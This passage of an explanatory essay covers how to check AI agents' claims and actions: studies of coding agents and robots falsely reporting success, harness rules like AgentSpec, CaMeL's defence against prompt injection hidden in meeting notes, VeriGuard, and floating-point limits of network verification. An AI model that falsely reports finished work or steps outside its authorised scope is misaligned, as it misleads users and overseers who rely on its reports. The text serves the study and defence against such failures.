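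Training may be the cause. If the people or programs that grade a model's work can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, they reward both. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, but 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading.

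The problem also appears in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction to create a table because each began with a comment. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a disputed claim.

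Robots controlled by language models make similar mistakes. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), an agent using OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two using versions of Anthropic's Opus did so in 34% and 27%. Each agent made 75 attempts. Astra's agent failed 20 of them, so its 15% represents only 3 false claims.

Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate rates, but one of their cases shows how an agent can complete an action without achieving its purpose. A researcher wanted an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its email program and announced that the reset was complete. It had lost access to its mail and hadn't properly checked whether the secret was gone.

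A could rely on reputation with a human contractor, because a contractor who breaks promises loses work. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation doesn't work the same way for language-model agents. An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and somebody can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. The agent also may not respond to penalties as a person would. A can still learn from the past behaviour of an agent whose parts stay fixed, but would have to start a new record after each change. Hu and colleagues recommend constraining agents in advance.

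### A gate in front of the tools

Since every action passes through the harness, A can put the proof requirement there. AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun (2025), is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response. A rule for the tank might be:

- **Trigger:** B calls `open_valve`.
- **Check:** the gauge reading plus 5 times the requested minutes is above 95.
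- **Response:** block the call and tell B why.

Suppose the gauge reads 60, and B sends its six-minute proof followed by a call for nine minutes:

1. The harness recognises the call and runs the rule before doing anything else.
2. The rule takes the level directly from the gauge. It doesn't use B's proof, its promise or any level that B has written down.
3. It calculates 60 + 5 × 9 = 105, which is above 95, so the harness blocks the call.
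4. The harness adds the reason to B's text, and B calls again with six minutes.
5. The rule calculates 90 and lets the call through. An ordinary timer then closes the valve after six minutes, whether or not anything runs B again.

An engineer can prove once that any call the rule accepts keeps the level at or below 100, given an accurate gauge and an inflow of 5. B then doesn't have to prove anything, and A doesn't have to understand the network. For a more complicated tool, the harness could require a proof with each call, as the gate between B's search program and the valve does.

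The rule has to count water that B has already ordered. If B makes a second six-minute call just after the first, the gauge still reads about 60, so the rule allows both calls. If the timer adds the periods together, the level reaches 120. The rule also has to cover every route to the valve. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could run almost any command and edit their own instructions, so a rule about one tool, or a rule stored in those instructions, would have guaranteed very little.

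Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of tests with agents that run code. It blocked all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks and made simulated self-driving cars obey the traffic rules it enforced. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

Some policies have to consider where a piece of information came from. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects agents from instructions that outsiders hide in emails or documents. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name:

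1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it do anything else.
3. The interpreter that runs the program labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
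4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the policy for sending email. If somebody has replaced Bob's address in the notes with a stranger's, the stranger has no permission to read the document, and the interpreter stops.

The text in the notes can change the values in the program but not its steps. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing such agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an agent without this protection completed 84%. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text from the models, which raises the cost of each task. The guarantee covers what the agent does with its tools, but not whether its answers are true. If the notes are wrong about what Bob said, the agent's summary will be wrong too.

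A gate of this kind enforces only promises not to do something. To check whether B has filled the tank, A can have the harness read the gauge before it accepts a report that the job is done.

### Who writes the policy

In CaMeL, engineers write a policy for each tool as ordinary code. They can do this for sending email, where the main question is who may read what, but it is harder for a general-purpose agent, which may have hundreds of tools and new tasks every day.

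Language models can write rules too. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household tasks. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. Its rules for self-driving cars prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but A would still need some way to find the missing rules.

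In VeriGuard, by Lesly Miculicich and colleagues at Google (2025), a language model turns the user's description of what is safe into formal conditions and writes a policy program to enforce them. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the conditions, and the model revises the program if the proof fails. During the task, the harness runs the finished program before each action. Writing and verifying the program is slow, but it happens before the agent starts work, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions.

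The proof shows that the program meets the formal conditions, but if the model has misunderstood the user, the program and the conditions can be wrong in the same way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) indicates how often this can happen. GPT-4o, now long out of date, wrote formal descriptions of planning tasks, of which 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. An automatic planner could have solved most of the others without error and still achieved the wrong goal.

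People make such mistakes too. The same paper describes an analysis of 413 failed attempts by one strong robot agent. In 79 of them, the success test included a requirement that nobody had told the agent about, and in 19 it contradicted the instructions. So the test was partly or wholly at fault in nearly a quarter of the apparent failures. A check on the state of the world is better evidence than an agent's report, but someone still has to review what the check measures.

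In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The authorised scope for A's tank fits into one inequality. A customer who asks a general-purpose agent to fix a fault in a company's software also has a scope in mind, but probably describes it in a sentence or two and leaves most of it unsaid, perhaps including that the agent should leave other people's computers alone. OpenAI can't write a formal policy for every such request in advance, so it has to rely partly on the model's tendency to stay within limits. When tests showed that this tendency was unreliable, the company gave up a planned release of one of its most advanced models.

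### Proofs about the network itself

It would be better to prove that the network itself never makes a forbidden call. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks. Suppose a tiny network controls a valve. From the gauge reading x, it calculates h, which is x − 90 or zero, whichever is larger. It then calculates the score s = h − 4 and closes the valve if s is positive. To prove that it closes the valve at every reading from 95 to 100, we calculate the range of each value. Over those readings, h lies between 5 and 10, so s lies between 1 and 6 and the valve always closes. A verifier for neural networks carries such ranges through every layer, so it covers infinitely many inputs at once.

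This approach is far from working for large language models, which have billions of weights or more and take text as input. Nobody knows how to express "the call stays within what the user authorised" as a condition on ranges of numbers.

Even for a small network, the proof usually concerns exact arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds. Numbers in a common 32-bit format have about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

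- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

If a network's score is this sum and the valve closes when the score is above ½, the valve closes in exact arithmetic but stays open on a machine that adds in the first order.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that a verifier had declared *robust* for certain images, meaning that no sufficiently small change to the image could alter the answer. They found changes within the permitted size that did alter the running network's answer, because the verifier did not account for rounding errors.

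A more careful verifier allows for rounding in its own calculations, so the range it reports certainly contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity show that the deployed network's result can still fall outside that range. In the example above, the verifier could correctly report that the exact score lies between 0.99 and 1.01, while the deployed network calculates 0. The researchers call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its range contains the exact result, and *practically sound* if its range contains every result the deployed network can produce. They built networks whose answers depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave a wrong guarantee for some of them.

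Practical soundness is harder because the same network may not always add numbers in the same order. Graphics processors divide a long sum among many small units, and the division can change with the hardware, the software or the number of requests the machine is handling together. A verifier would have to cover every order that might occur. Attestation of the weights and the program would not by itself establish which order was used.

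Engineers can instead fix the precision and order of the arithmetic and verify that exact calculation. Or they can use whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order as long as they stay within the machine's range. Either option may make the network slower or less accurate.

The rule in front of `open_valve` doesn't have this difficulty with the network's arithmetic, because it checks the number of minutes in the finished call. If the call is for nine minutes, 60 + 45 is more than 95 regardless of how the network rounded its calculations.
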